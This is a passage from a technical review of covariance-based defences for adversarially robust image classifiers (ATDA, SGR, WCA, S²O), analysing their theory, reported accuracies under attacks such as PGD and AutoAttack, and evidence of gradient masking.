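At the lower learning rate, accuracy rises slightly under FGSM and falls sharply under PGD, which is the pattern of catastrophic overfitting. The random starting point also matters a lot. Song and colleagues didn't use one in their PGD attack, so their 68.6% on Fashion-MNIST may be too high. Liu and colleagues probably used larger budgets too, since elsewhere in their paper they set ε to 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST, twice the original value.

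Liu and colleagues argue that the failure must lie in ATDA's objective, since a lower learning rate should reach an equally good or better solution. This conclusion is too strong, because learning rates often affect which solution a network finds. But the experiment does show that matching FGSM outputs doesn't reliably protect against PGD. Their plots of the network's features on MNIST support this finding. FGSM images mixed with clean images of the same class, while images from the iterative attack formed a separate group.

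They also added ATDA's penalty terms to training with an iterative attack, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy under that attack stayed the same or fell slightly, and accuracy under PGD with a random start got worse, especially when λ was 0.15 or more. This agrees with the small loss that Song and colleagues found on Fashion-MNIST but doesn't explain their gains of about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Nobody appears to have tested their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models with AutoAttack.

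Liu and colleagues report that their own competing single-step method improves accuracy over ATDA by 35.67% on CIFAR-10. They used a budget of 8/255, so ATDA's poor result is compatible with the good result Croce and Hein report at 4/255.

### Why matched distributions can still give wrong predictions

A more basic problem would remain even if ATDA trained on perfect attacks, because its matching terms ignore which image produced which logits.

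An attack on the two-output classifier can make every prediction wrong while both matching terms stay at zero. If it moves every class A image from (2, −2) to (−2, 2) and every class B image the other way, half the attacked images are still at each point, so the mean and covariance don't change. If it swaps only 10% of each class, both terms are still zero and robust accuracy is 90%. Matching higher-order statistics as well wouldn't help in either case, because the clean and adversarial outputs have identical distributions.

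*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL may miss higher-order structure, but the problem here is the loss of the link between each image and its label. Song and colleagues added the class term because matching the distributions doesn't guarantee that images with the same label end up close together. In the swapped example, the class term is about 8 for each attacked image if the centres stay at the clean logits. The ordinary classification loss is about 4. ATDA as a whole therefore penalizes the swap, but the covariance term doesn't contribute to the penalty.

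Song and colleagues' own measurements on Fashion-MNIST show how weak the link between distribution and accuracy can be. They measured the distance between the mean logits of clean and attacked test images:

| Training | Attack | Distance between means | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FGSM | 2.174 | 90.5 | 8.3 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 5.353 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| Provably robust | PGD | 0.101 | 76.9 | 66.8 |
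| ATDA | PGD | 0.019 | 85.5 | 68.6 |

FGSM training produced more than twice the distance that ordinary training did, yet the model classified nearly all the FGSM images correctly. Under ATDA the distance was almost zero, but PGD still lowered accuracy by 16.9 points. The provably robust model, which was trained on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, had a distance five times as large and lost only 10.1 points. The distances also depend on the scale of each network's logits, so small differences between models mean little. Song and colleagues don't report the corresponding covariance distances.

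TRADES avoids the problem by comparing the model's predictions for each image and its attacked copy. If every pair matches, the distributions match too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Matching covariances is therefore a weaker requirement, and a method that already compares pairs may gain little from it.

### Later methods

*Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) replaces ATDA's fixed statistics with a second classifier, trained to predict from the features whether an image is clean or attacked. The main network learns to classify the image while making that prediction harder. The second classifier can use any difference between the two feature distributions, including differences that don't affect the mean or covariance. Levi and colleagues report consistent improvements over other adversarial training methods under AutoAttack.

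Their method still matches distributions, so in the swapped example the second classifier could only guess. They justify the approach with a bound from domain adaptation, which assumes that the correct labelling rule is the same in both domains. That assumption is reasonable for pixels, since a small change to an image doesn't turn a cat into a dog, but it can fail for the learned features. After the swap, logits of (2, −2) belong to class A if the image is clean and to class B if it is attacked.

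*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) aligns the features of attacked images with class prototypes learned from clean images, rather than matching covariances. The target depends on the label, so a swap between classes would incur a penalty. The paper reports a better balance of clean and AutoAttack accuracy than its baselines achieve.

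No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to match clean and adversarial covariances and report AutoAttack results at the usual budgets. The closest recent work is *AdCorDA* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024), which uses CORAL to refine a classifier after ordinary training. It perturbs the training images that the network misclassifies until the network classifies them correctly. It then trains for 20 more epochs, matching the covariance of the corrected training set to that of the original one.

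For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.92% to as much as 50.97%, but the attack used ε = 0.0005, which is about one sixtieth of 8/255 and less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. Most of the gain came without any perturbed images, since accuracy reached 47.63% when Shen and colleagues left out the misclassified images instead of correcting them. They compare the refined networks with the original ones, so the gain includes the effects of both the extra training and the covariance term.

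## Using the covariance of perturbations and of injected noise

Structured gradient regularization (SGR) and weight-covariance alignment (WCA) both use the covariance matrix of noise in their training objectives. In SGR, the noise represents adversarial changes to the pixels, and training makes the network less sensitive to it. WCA instead adds random noise to the network's features and trains the network so that this noise affects the class scores more. Both methods date from before 2022, and researchers have since mostly moved away from them.

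### From input noise to a penalty on gradients

Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, start from the idea of training on noisy images. Suppose we add a small random perturbation ξ, with mean zero and covariance Σ, to an image x with label y. The network gives the correct label a probability φ_y, so the cross-entropy loss is ℓ = −ln φ_y. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of this loss with respect to the pixels, a Taylor expansion gives

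$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\xi)]\approx \ell(x)+\mathbb{E}[g^\top\xi]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\xi^\top H\xi]=\ell(x)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$$

The noise has mean zero, so the gradient term vanishes and the covariance enters through the curvature. This derivation is therefore second-order in both the Taylor and the statistical sense.

H is too large to compute for every image, but the chain rule splits it into two parts:

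$$H=g\,g^\top-\frac{\nabla^2\phi_y}{\phi_y}$$

Roth and colleagues drop the second part. If the network's probabilities are exactly right, each label y occurs with probability φ_y, so the average of the dropped part over the labels is the sum of ∇²φ_y over all classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, so that sum is zero. The remaining objective needs only the gradient:

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,g^\top\Sigma\,g\Big]$$

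This argument is weak for a network that has fitted its training data. Take a two-class classifier with a linear score wᵀx that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The exact noise term is ½ × 0.99 × 0.01 × wᵀΣw, which is 99 times the penalty (with λ = 1) of ½ × 0.01² × wᵀΣw. The two would agree on average if 1% of the images classified with this confidence had the other label, because the gradient on those images is large. But a network that classifies every training image correctly has no such images. The penalty then almost vanishes wherever the network is confident, even if an attacker could easily change its prediction.

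### Independent and correlated noise on two pixels

For a two-pixel image with noise of variance 1 on each pixel, the table gives the penalty ½gᵀΣg for three gradients. The last column gives the largest increase in the loss that an ℓ∞ attacker could cause if the loss were linear.

| Gradient g | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.8 | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.50 | 4.10 | 3ε |
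| (2, −1) | 2.50 | 0.90 | 3ε |
| (2, −1.6) | 3.28 | 0.72 | 3.6ε |

As in the earlier two-feature model, the effects of correlated noise reinforce each other for (2, 1) and largely cancel for (2, −1).

With correlated noise, a network can even lower the penalty by becoming more sensitive. Changing its sensitivities from (2, −1) to (2, −1.6) reduces the penalty from 0.90 to 0.72, although the attacker can do 20% more damage by moving the two pixels in opposite directions. With independent noise, the same change raises the penalty. A correlated Σ is therefore useful only if the attacks the network will face have similar correlations.

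### Estimating the covariance from attacks

Roth and colleagues take Σ from adversarial perturbations. For each batch of m images, they compute perturbations ξ₁, …, ξ_m and update a running average:

$$\hat\Sigma_t=(1-\beta)\,\hat\Sigma_{t-1}+\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i\,\xi_i^\top$$

They set β to 0.1, so a batch's influence falls by 10% at every step and is below a tenth of its original value after 22 steps. This lets the estimate follow the attacks as the network changes. As in S²O, the estimate is strictly a second-moment matrix rather than a covariance matrix, but the difference hardly matters here because the second moments were typically about a thousand times larger than the contribution from the mean.

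The attacked images serve only to estimate Σ, and the network trains on clean images. Roth and colleagues tried FGSM perturbations, PGD perturbations, raw loss gradients, and the signs of those gradients, and all four performed almost identically.

For CIFAR-10, Σ has more than nine million entries. To save memory, Roth and colleagues assume that the covariance between two pixels depends only on the distance between them and on their colour channels. They also rescale Σ so that its average diagonal entry matches that of the image data. This makes λ a noise-to-signal ratio, but it also removes the size of the perturbations, so the attack budget ε no longer directly affects the strength of the penalty.

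### Short-range correlations

To examine Σ, Roth and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and attacked every test image with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool (an iterative attack that searches for a small change that alters the prediction). FGSM and PGD gave nearly identical covariance matrices. The correlation between two pixels' perturbations fell with distance much faster than the correlation between the image pixels themselves. Roth and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks rely too much on local patterns and too little on features that extend across the image.

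Other researchers have studied the same property through spatial frequencies, which are low when a perturbation changes slowly across an image and high when it changes from pixel to pixel. Perturbations with only short-range correlations spread more evenly over the frequencies than natural images do. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that perturbations of an ordinarily trained network are spread evenly in this way, and that they shift towards low frequencies after adversarial training. Σ therefore depends on how robust the network already is, which is a good reason to keep updating Σ.

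The finding doesn't carry over to all images. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that adversarial examples are neither high-frequency nor low-frequency in general, and that the balance depends on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the balance to both the dataset and the model. In its experiments, CIFAR-10 models were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while Tiny ImageNet models were much more vulnerable to low ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) tested three datasets, four networks and two attacks. It found most of the perturbation in the higher-frequency parts of the low-frequency bands, but could not separate the perturbation completely from the image.

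### Accuracy with SGR

Roth and colleagues compared SGR with a plain gradient-norm penalty, which is SGR with Σ set to the identity matrix. They also trained a network on a mixture of clean and PGD images. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD. In the last column, the perturbations come from a separate, normally trained network.

| Training | Clean | Direct PGD, 4/255 | Direct PGD, 8/255 | Transferred PGD, 8/255 |
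|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 13.9 | 11.2 | n/a |
| Gradient norm | 83.3 | 37.0 | 11.2 | 75.0 |
| SGR | 84.2 | 33.7 | 10.0 | 74.3 |
| PGD images, 4/255 | 81.9 | 56.1 | n/a | n/a |
| PGD images, 8/255 | 77.7 | n/a | 40.5 | 76.2 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, SGR gives no protection against direct PGD. Its 10.0% accuracy is what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. Its accuracy under transfer attacks is much higher, at 74.3%, but these attacks are normally weaker than direct ones.

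Roth and colleagues chose λ to preserve clean accuracy, so a stronger penalty might have done better. At 4/255, they also report SGR networks with larger λ, which had 80 to 82% clean accuracy and 46 to 48% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Training on PGD images gave 57.8% under the same attack, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gradient-norm penalty reached 46.7%, so the covariance again made almost no difference. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the short range of the correlations in adversarial perturbations, which makes Σ fairly similar to the identity matrix and weakens the case for including the covariance.

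SGR did much better on a test with noise that was correlated over long distances in the image. Roth and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations of this kind for each image and counted the worst result. When the noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 65.8% with SGR, 48.7% with the gradient-norm penalty and 57.9% for a network trained on such noise. They write that SGR approaches the gradient-norm penalty as the correlation range of the test noise shrinks to zero, which suggests that they gave SGR the covariance of the test noise in this experiment. If so, the network was trained to resist the same kind of noise it was tested on. The worst of 100 random draws is also a far weaker test than an optimized attack.

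Long-range attacks are a concern, however. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that leading ImageNet defences of the time were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues did not have this weakness.

### What followed SGR

Later theory examined the worst direction instead of average noise. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) analyzed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels. Its operator norm is the largest factor by which it can amplify an input change. They proved that a form of PGD training is equivalent to penalizing this norm at the training images. The proof covers attacks that maximize the distance between the clean and attacked scores, and its linear approximation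 is exact only while the same ReLU units stay active. Because the operator norm covers all directions within the budget, the network can't lower it by relying on cancellation between correlated pixels. But computing it takes as long as PGD training.

Plain gradient penalties are older, and *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) traces them to Drucker and LeCun in 1991. That paper matches the penalty to the attack by using the dual norm, which for ℓ∞ attacks is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the two-pixel example, this sum rises from 3 to 3.6 when the gradient changes from (2, −1) to (2, −1.6), so the penalty discourages the change that correlated noise encouraged.

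Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, showed that such a penalty can work well without any covariance. They used it to train a Swin vision transformer on clean ImageNet images only. The model reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, and training took about 60% as much computation. The result depended on smooth activation functions. When they applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU, clean accuracy fell sharply and robustness barely improved, but with a smooth function in place of ReLU, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. Roth and colleagues used ReLU in all their networks, which may partly explain why both of their penalties did poorly.

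### The theorem behind weight-covariance alignment

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add Gaussian noise z to the features f(x) entering the last layer. For two classes, the score is

$$h(x)=w^\top\big(f(x)+z\big)+b,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

The sign of the score determines the class. The network learns Σ together with its weights, and the noise stays on after training.

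WCA raises wᵀΣw, the variance of the score. SGR would lower it in a linear two-class classifier, where its gradient g is a multiple of w and its penalty gᵀΣg is therefore a multiple of wᵀΣw. This difference makes sense because the noise represents the attacker in SGR but is part of the defence in WCA.

The theorem limits how much an attack can raise the probability of an error. Write M for the margin without noise, which is positive if the classifier is right. Since the noisy margin is normal with mean M and variance wᵀΣw, the probability of an error is

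$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-M}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an attack can lower the margin by at most Δ. The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), so the probability of an error rises by at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

For example, let two features have noise of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A weight vector aligned with the common direction of the noise, w = (1, 1)/√2, gives

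$$w^\top\Sigma w=\tfrac12\,(1+1+2\times0.8)=1.8$$

The vector w = (1, −1)/√2 has the same length but gives only ½(1 + 1 − 1.6) = 0.2. If Δ = 0.5, the bound on the increase in error is 15 percentage points for the aligned vector and 45 for this one. The weights therefore need to align with the eigenvectors of Σ that have large eigenvalues. Eustratiadis and colleagues describe the aim only as aligning the weights with the eigenvectors of Σ, which doesn't distinguish between these two vectors because both are eigenvectors.

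The theorem covers only the increase in error, which noise can reduce by making the classifier worse on clean images. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and an attack can lower it by 3. Without noise, the attack raises the error probability from 0 to 100%. With a noise variance of 100, the attack raises it from 42% to 54%. The increase is only 12 percentage points, mainly because the classifier is already close to guessing on the clean image.

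Noise also can't make a vulnerable two-class network reliable. If the noisy classifier is right more than half the time at every point within the attacker's budget, the margin without noise is positive at each of those points, so the same network would resist the attack with the noise switched off. When a noisy network appears robust, either training with noise has made the network itself robust, or the noise makes a successful attack harder to find and the measured accuracy is too high.

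### Why the reward needs a limit

With C classes, Eustratiadis and colleagues minimize the classification loss minus the reward

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln\big(w_i^\top\Sigma\,w_i\big)$$

Doubling every weight vector raises the reward by ln 4, or about 1.39, for each class. This doesn't improve robustness, because Δ also doubles and the bound stays the same. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise raises the reward just as much. This halves the bound but also makes clean predictions less reliable. Without a limit, training could keep increasing the reward by scaling up the weights or the noise instead of aligning the two.

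Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore penalize the squared size of the last layer's weights and of the covariance parameters. Accuracy under PGD was 71.4% with this penalty, compared with 53.2% when they set a fixed limit on both instead.

The penalty doesn't apply to the size of the features. If the earlier layers made every feature ten times larger, the margin and Δ would both grow tenfold while the noise stayed the same. The noise would then hardly affect predictions, even though the reward for noise would be unchanged. This may have happened to some extent, since WCA's clean accuracy of 93.2% was almost the same as the 93.3% of an undefended network. Large margins can also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which is one of the ways PGD fails.

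### The original results with WCA

WCA trains on clean images only. The original experiments tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against 10-step PGD at 8/255. Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged the gradient at each PGD step over 50 noise draws (expectation over transformation), after finding that accuracy stopped falling at about 40 draws.

| | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
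|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3 | 3.9 | 72.2 | 1.2 |
| WCA, independent noise | 93.1 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| WCA, correlated noise | 93.2 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 42.7 |

On these figures, correlated noise adds 15.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.9 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result would also have been much better than adversarial training's, with no loss of clean accuracy.

Other experiments in the same paper cast doubt on it. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 49.0% under Square Attack, compared with 71.2% under a stronger version of PGD with 100 random restarts. When a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than a gradient-based one, it is a warning sign of gradient masking. Eustratiadis and colleagues include this sign in their checklist, but they dismiss it by comparing PGD with an attack that changes only a few pixels.

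Even the 49.0% may be too high. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. Accuracy under Square Attack at that budget was still 28.6%, so the attack missed many perturbations that would have worked.

The effect of noise on a fixed network also suggests masking. Eustratiadis and colleagues trained a network without noise, froze its weights and then trained only the noise. With the noise, the network reached 41.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 3.9% for the undefended network, while clean accuracy remained at 93.1%. The weights had not changed, so much of this gain probably came from making the attack less effective.

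Adding adversarial training to WCA changed PGD accuracy from 71.4% to 70.4%, or to 70.7% with a mixture of clean and attacked images. Eustratiadis and colleagues take this as evidence that training on clean images is enough. But adversarial training usually improves robustness greatly, so the result may instead mean that PGD wasn't measuring WCA's robustness properly.

### Later evaluations of WCA

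The same research group later found a stronger attack. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues observed that WCA and several other defences make the loss vary erratically between nearby images. Averaging over noise draws gives a better gradient at one image but no information about its surroundings. They therefore also averaged the gradient over 16 randomly shifted copies of the image. With 16 noise draws per copy, each attack step uses 256 gradients.

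They retrained the WCA networks and attacked them at 8/255:

| Data, network | PGD, 10 steps | With smoothing | PGD, 100 steps | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 41.7 | 27.4 | 39.0 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 63.6 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 44.5 |

The strongest attack lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy to 37.6%, below the 47.1% that ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training achieved under AutoAttack in Jin and colleagues' experiments. In the 2022 paper, Eustratiadis and colleagues call this kind of robustness a form of gradient obfuscation (also called gradient masking) and conclude that it isn't an adequate defence.

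Another experiment, on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD, tested the two kinds of averaging alone and together. Accuracy was 72.0% with a single gradient per step, 58.4% with 16 noise draws, 61.1% with 16 shifted copies and 53.3% with both. In the original paper, 50 noise draws lowered accuracy only from 75.1% to 71.4%. The retraining may account for some of this difference, but the original evaluation probably overstated WCA's robustness even against attacks without smoothing.

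The WideResNet figure of 44.5% on CIFAR-100 is still suspiciously high. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the same type of network trained with TRADES+AWP reached only 28.5% under AutoAttack on that dataset. Training with noise and clean images is unlikely to do so much better, so a stronger attack would probably lower the figure further.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain why randomized networks are hard to evaluate. An attacker computes the perturbation with one set of noise draws, but the network classifies the image with another. Using more draws strengthens the attack but can't completely remove the effect of randomness. The attack is weaker when the gradients vary more between draws or the average gradient has a smaller norm. WCA rewards noise that has a large effect on the scores, which may well make the gradients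 vary more.

Later work kept using the original WCA figures after they had become doubtful. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) copies the 71.4% from the 2021 paper and claims an improvement of about 11.5% over it. Since that baseline is unreliable, the comparison provides little information about either method.

AutoAttack might not have exposed the problem. Boytsov (2025) built a randomized ensemble of CIFAR-10 classifiers that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255 but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

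Research on random noise has continued in certified defences, which guarantee that no attack within a given budget will succeed. One common approach, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) extends the guarantee to noise with any invertible covariance matrix. But for practical reasons, its method uses independent noise with a different variance in each dimension, so it leaves out the correlations that WCA tried to exploit.

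## What covariance objectives change in the learned representation

S²O changes the features that enter a network's last layer to reduce correlations among the weights. Its gains in robust accuracy could come from this change, or they could be a side effect that many other penalties would also have.

### Correlations, eigenvalues and effective dimension

The most direct measure of how features vary together is the average size of their off-diagonal correlations. It depends on the choice of coordinates, so a rotation that mixes the features changes it without losing any information.

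The eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix don't change under rotation. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal direction, and there are many ways to summarize them as an effective dimension. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) uses the participation ratio:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions and close to 1 when one direction dominates. For example, if three features each have variance 4/3 and every pair has covariance 1/3, the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is then 16/6, or about 2.67, out of a maximum of 3.

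Effective rank is based on the entropy of the spectrum and gives 2.83 for the same eigenvalues. *GRAPE* (2026) computes it on the features of attacked images to decide which parts of a network to enlarge during adversarial training. A third measure counts the principal directions needed to cover 95% of the variance, and here all three are needed.

Uncorrelated features can still have a low effective dimension. For example, three uncorrelated features with variances of 100, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of only 1.04. This matters for S²O because the participation ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, while S²O's normalized inverse depends mostly on the smallest. In the earlier example of 512 features that share a common factor, the S²O penalty was 513, almost at its minimum of 512, but the participation ratio is about 4.

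These measures also don't show which directions the classifier uses. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) addresses this by keeping only the top K principal directions of a robust network's features, then measuring clean and robust accuracy.

### What Jin and colleagues measured

S²O lowered the spectral norms and raised the determinant under both the Laplace and the sampling estimates of R. Jin and colleagues compared one network trained with S²O to one trained without it, and also found that individual correlations were weaker with S²O on both clean and adversarial data. They don't say which weights they chose, and they report the norms and determinants only in normalized form.

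The Laplace estimate is built from the same normalized inverse that the S²O penalty is meant to shrink, so it is not an independent check. A lower value mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty.

The sampling estimate is more independent, but its samples come from 50 consecutive epochs of one training run. Even if the 50 sets of weights were independent, two uncorrelated weights would have a correlation of about ±0.14 by chance. Chance correlations can be much larger when weights drift slowly from epoch to epoch; for two unrelated random walks, their standard deviation is about 0.5. The comparison between the two networks still has some value because both went through the same procedure, but Jin and colleagues don't report how much the estimates vary between training runs.

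Measurements at several values of the penalty strength α would have been more informative. If lower correlations cause robustness, the two should change together as α increases. Jin and colleagues don't report the correlations at each value of α they tested, or the eigenvalues or effective dimension of the features.

### The t-SNE plot

In the 2022 paper, Jin and colleagues also compare learned features visually as evidence of robustness. They trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus S²O. They then attacked each network with PGD-20 and plotted the features entering the last layer using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane. The classes look better separated with S²O, and they call this "a clear sign of increased robustness".

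The plot is weak evidence. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve group sizes or the distances between groups, and the picture can change with its settings and random starting point. Jin and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for these networks, so readers can't compare the plots with measured robustness.

The classes would also stay apart in this picture if misleading gradients kept PGD-20 from moving the features very far. A better attack could still mix them. This is a concern for S²O because its gains are smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. It would be more useful to measure the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class on images attacked with AutoAttack, because that margin determines the prediction.

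### What adversarial training does without a covariance term

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make the best theoretical case for separating features. They study a two-class problem in which the data form k clusters in d dimensions, with cluster centres at right angles to each other and of length √d. They prove that ordinary gradient descent gives each hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network weights close to an average of several cluster centres. The network classifies clean data almost perfectly but is easy to attack.

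A classifier that adds up the input's similarity to every centre in one class and subtracts its similarity to every centre in the other is less robust than one that picks the nearest centre, because an attacker can move the input against all the centres at once. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, a change of length √(d/k) = 10 takes an input from its cluster centre to the summing classifier's decision boundary. The nearest-centre classifier would withstand a change of about 71, half the distance between two centres.

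Units that average the same centres respond almost identically, so their features are highly correlated, while units that each detect one cluster have nearly uncorrelated features. In this setting, lower correlation accompanies greater robustness, as S²O would lead us to expect. But Li and colleagues get the uncorrelated features by training on finer labels that identify each cluster, without a correlation penalty or adversarial training, so their result doesn't imply that removing correlations would produce the same features.

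A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training reduces this overlap because the network drops features that a small perturbation can destroy, leaving fewer to store. In the paper's synthetic dataset, where the robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. In this account, the gain in robustness comes from which features the network keeps, and the reduced overlap is a consequence.

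Adversarially trained networks also share more features between classes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measures how much each feature contributes to each class's score, then compares these contributions across classes. Its overlap score was generally above 20 after adversarial training and much lower after standard training. A feature such as a wheel might support both "car" and "truck", so completely separate features for each class aren't necessarily a sign of robustness.

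### Do robust features have more dimensions or fewer?

Studies of the feature spectrum report conflicting results. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) compares ResNet-18 networks, which have 512 features at the last layer. It found that 12 principal directions covered 95% of the variance after standard training, compared with 143 after adversarial training.

The figure for standard training may be low because a network that fits its training data closely tends to gather each class into a tight cluster, and the centres of ten clusters span at most nine dimensions. Adversarial training fits the data less closely, so more variation remains within each class. If so, the extra dimensions could result from a harder training task rather than cause robustness.

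*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025), by contrast, compares ordinary backpropagation with an alternative training method and finds that the eigenvalues of the feature covariance decay more slowly after backpropagation. The paper uses this slower decay to explain the backpropagation-trained network's weaker robustness. Slower decay generally means a higher effective dimension. With 512 features, the participation ratio is about 28 if the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, and about 2.5 if it is proportional to 1/i².

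Other studies measure weights or sets of inputs rather than features. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites work by Langenberg and colleagues showing that adversarial training makes weight matrices sparser and lowers their effective rank. Its own experiments link a higher effective rank to robustness, but they test injected noise rather than adversarial attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of inputs a network assigns to a class. Across a group of robust ImageNet models, this set had a lower participation ratio in models with higher robust accuracy.

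These findings can all be true, because features, weights and sets of inputs needn't change in the same direction. But they don't establish what a covariance penalty should aim for. Even if S²O raised the effective dimension of the features, that wouldn't show that it had made them more robust.

### Why uncorrelated features can still be fragile

Feature correlations don't determine how a classifier responds to an attack. Suppose its score is wᵀa(x), where a(x) is the vector of features. We can multiply the features by any invertible matrix T and replace w with T^{-⊤}w, and the score will be the same for every input:

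$$(T^{-\top}w)^\top\,(T\,a(x))=w^\top a(x)$$

If T is the inverse square root of the second-moment matrix, the new features have the identity as their second-moment matrix, and the S²O penalty on clean images is at its minimum, but the classifier's robustness doesn't change. Features that have passed through a ReLU can't be negative, which rules out many of these transformations in ResNet-18. Still, the example shows that the same classifier can have high or low correlations between its features, depending on how we write them.

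What matters for a small attack is the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ changes the score by about wᵀJδ. Within an ℓ2 budget of ε, the largest change is therefore about

$$\varepsilon\,\|J^\top w\|_2$$

To first order, the largest change that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can make to a linear classifier's score is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of Jᵀw, where J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input and w is the classifier's weight vector. With several classes, w is the difference between the weight vectors of the correct class and a rival. This formula does not contain the covariance of the features.

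Two independent inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 show how much covariance and sensitivity can differ. Both classifiers below give each feature a weight of 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.03.

| Features | Correlation | Standard deviation of the score | Largest change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and 100x₂ | 0 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| x₁ and x₁ | 1 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

The uncorrelated features are far more fragile. The attacker can shift their score by about 2 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 standard deviations for the perfectly correlated features. The second input barely varies in the data, so the network has to amplify it a hundredfold to make it as large as the first. The covariance computed over the data looks ideal but does not show this amplification.

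A decorrelation penalty could encourage the network to rely on input patterns it hasn't used yet, because they are a good source of uncorrelated features. S²O keeps the adversarial training loss, which discourages this reliance, so the protection comes from that loss rather than the covariance term.

Computing the penalty on attacked images as well doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and an attack shifts each by an independent random amount with variance 1. The correlation falls to 0.25, so the penalty falls too, even though the attack has moved the features a long way.

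Comparing the features of each image with those of its attacked copy is more informative. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this at five points in a ResNet-18 trained with one-step attacks. The differences stayed small while training was stable, then rose suddenly in a few channels when robustness collapsed. Setting those channels to zero restored much of the accuracy on existing adversarial images, but this did not test attacks adapted to the altered network.

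During training, they also penalized the difference between the features of attacked images and those of randomly perturbed ones. A strong enough penalty at the second of the five points prevented the collapse. For networks trained at 12/255 and tested at 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 19.72% with a penalty coefficient of 200 and 16.77% with a coefficient of 100, which was too weak to prevent the collapse. At the other four points, no coefficient they tried worked. Limiting how far features move can therefore help, but it depends on where in the network the limit is applied.

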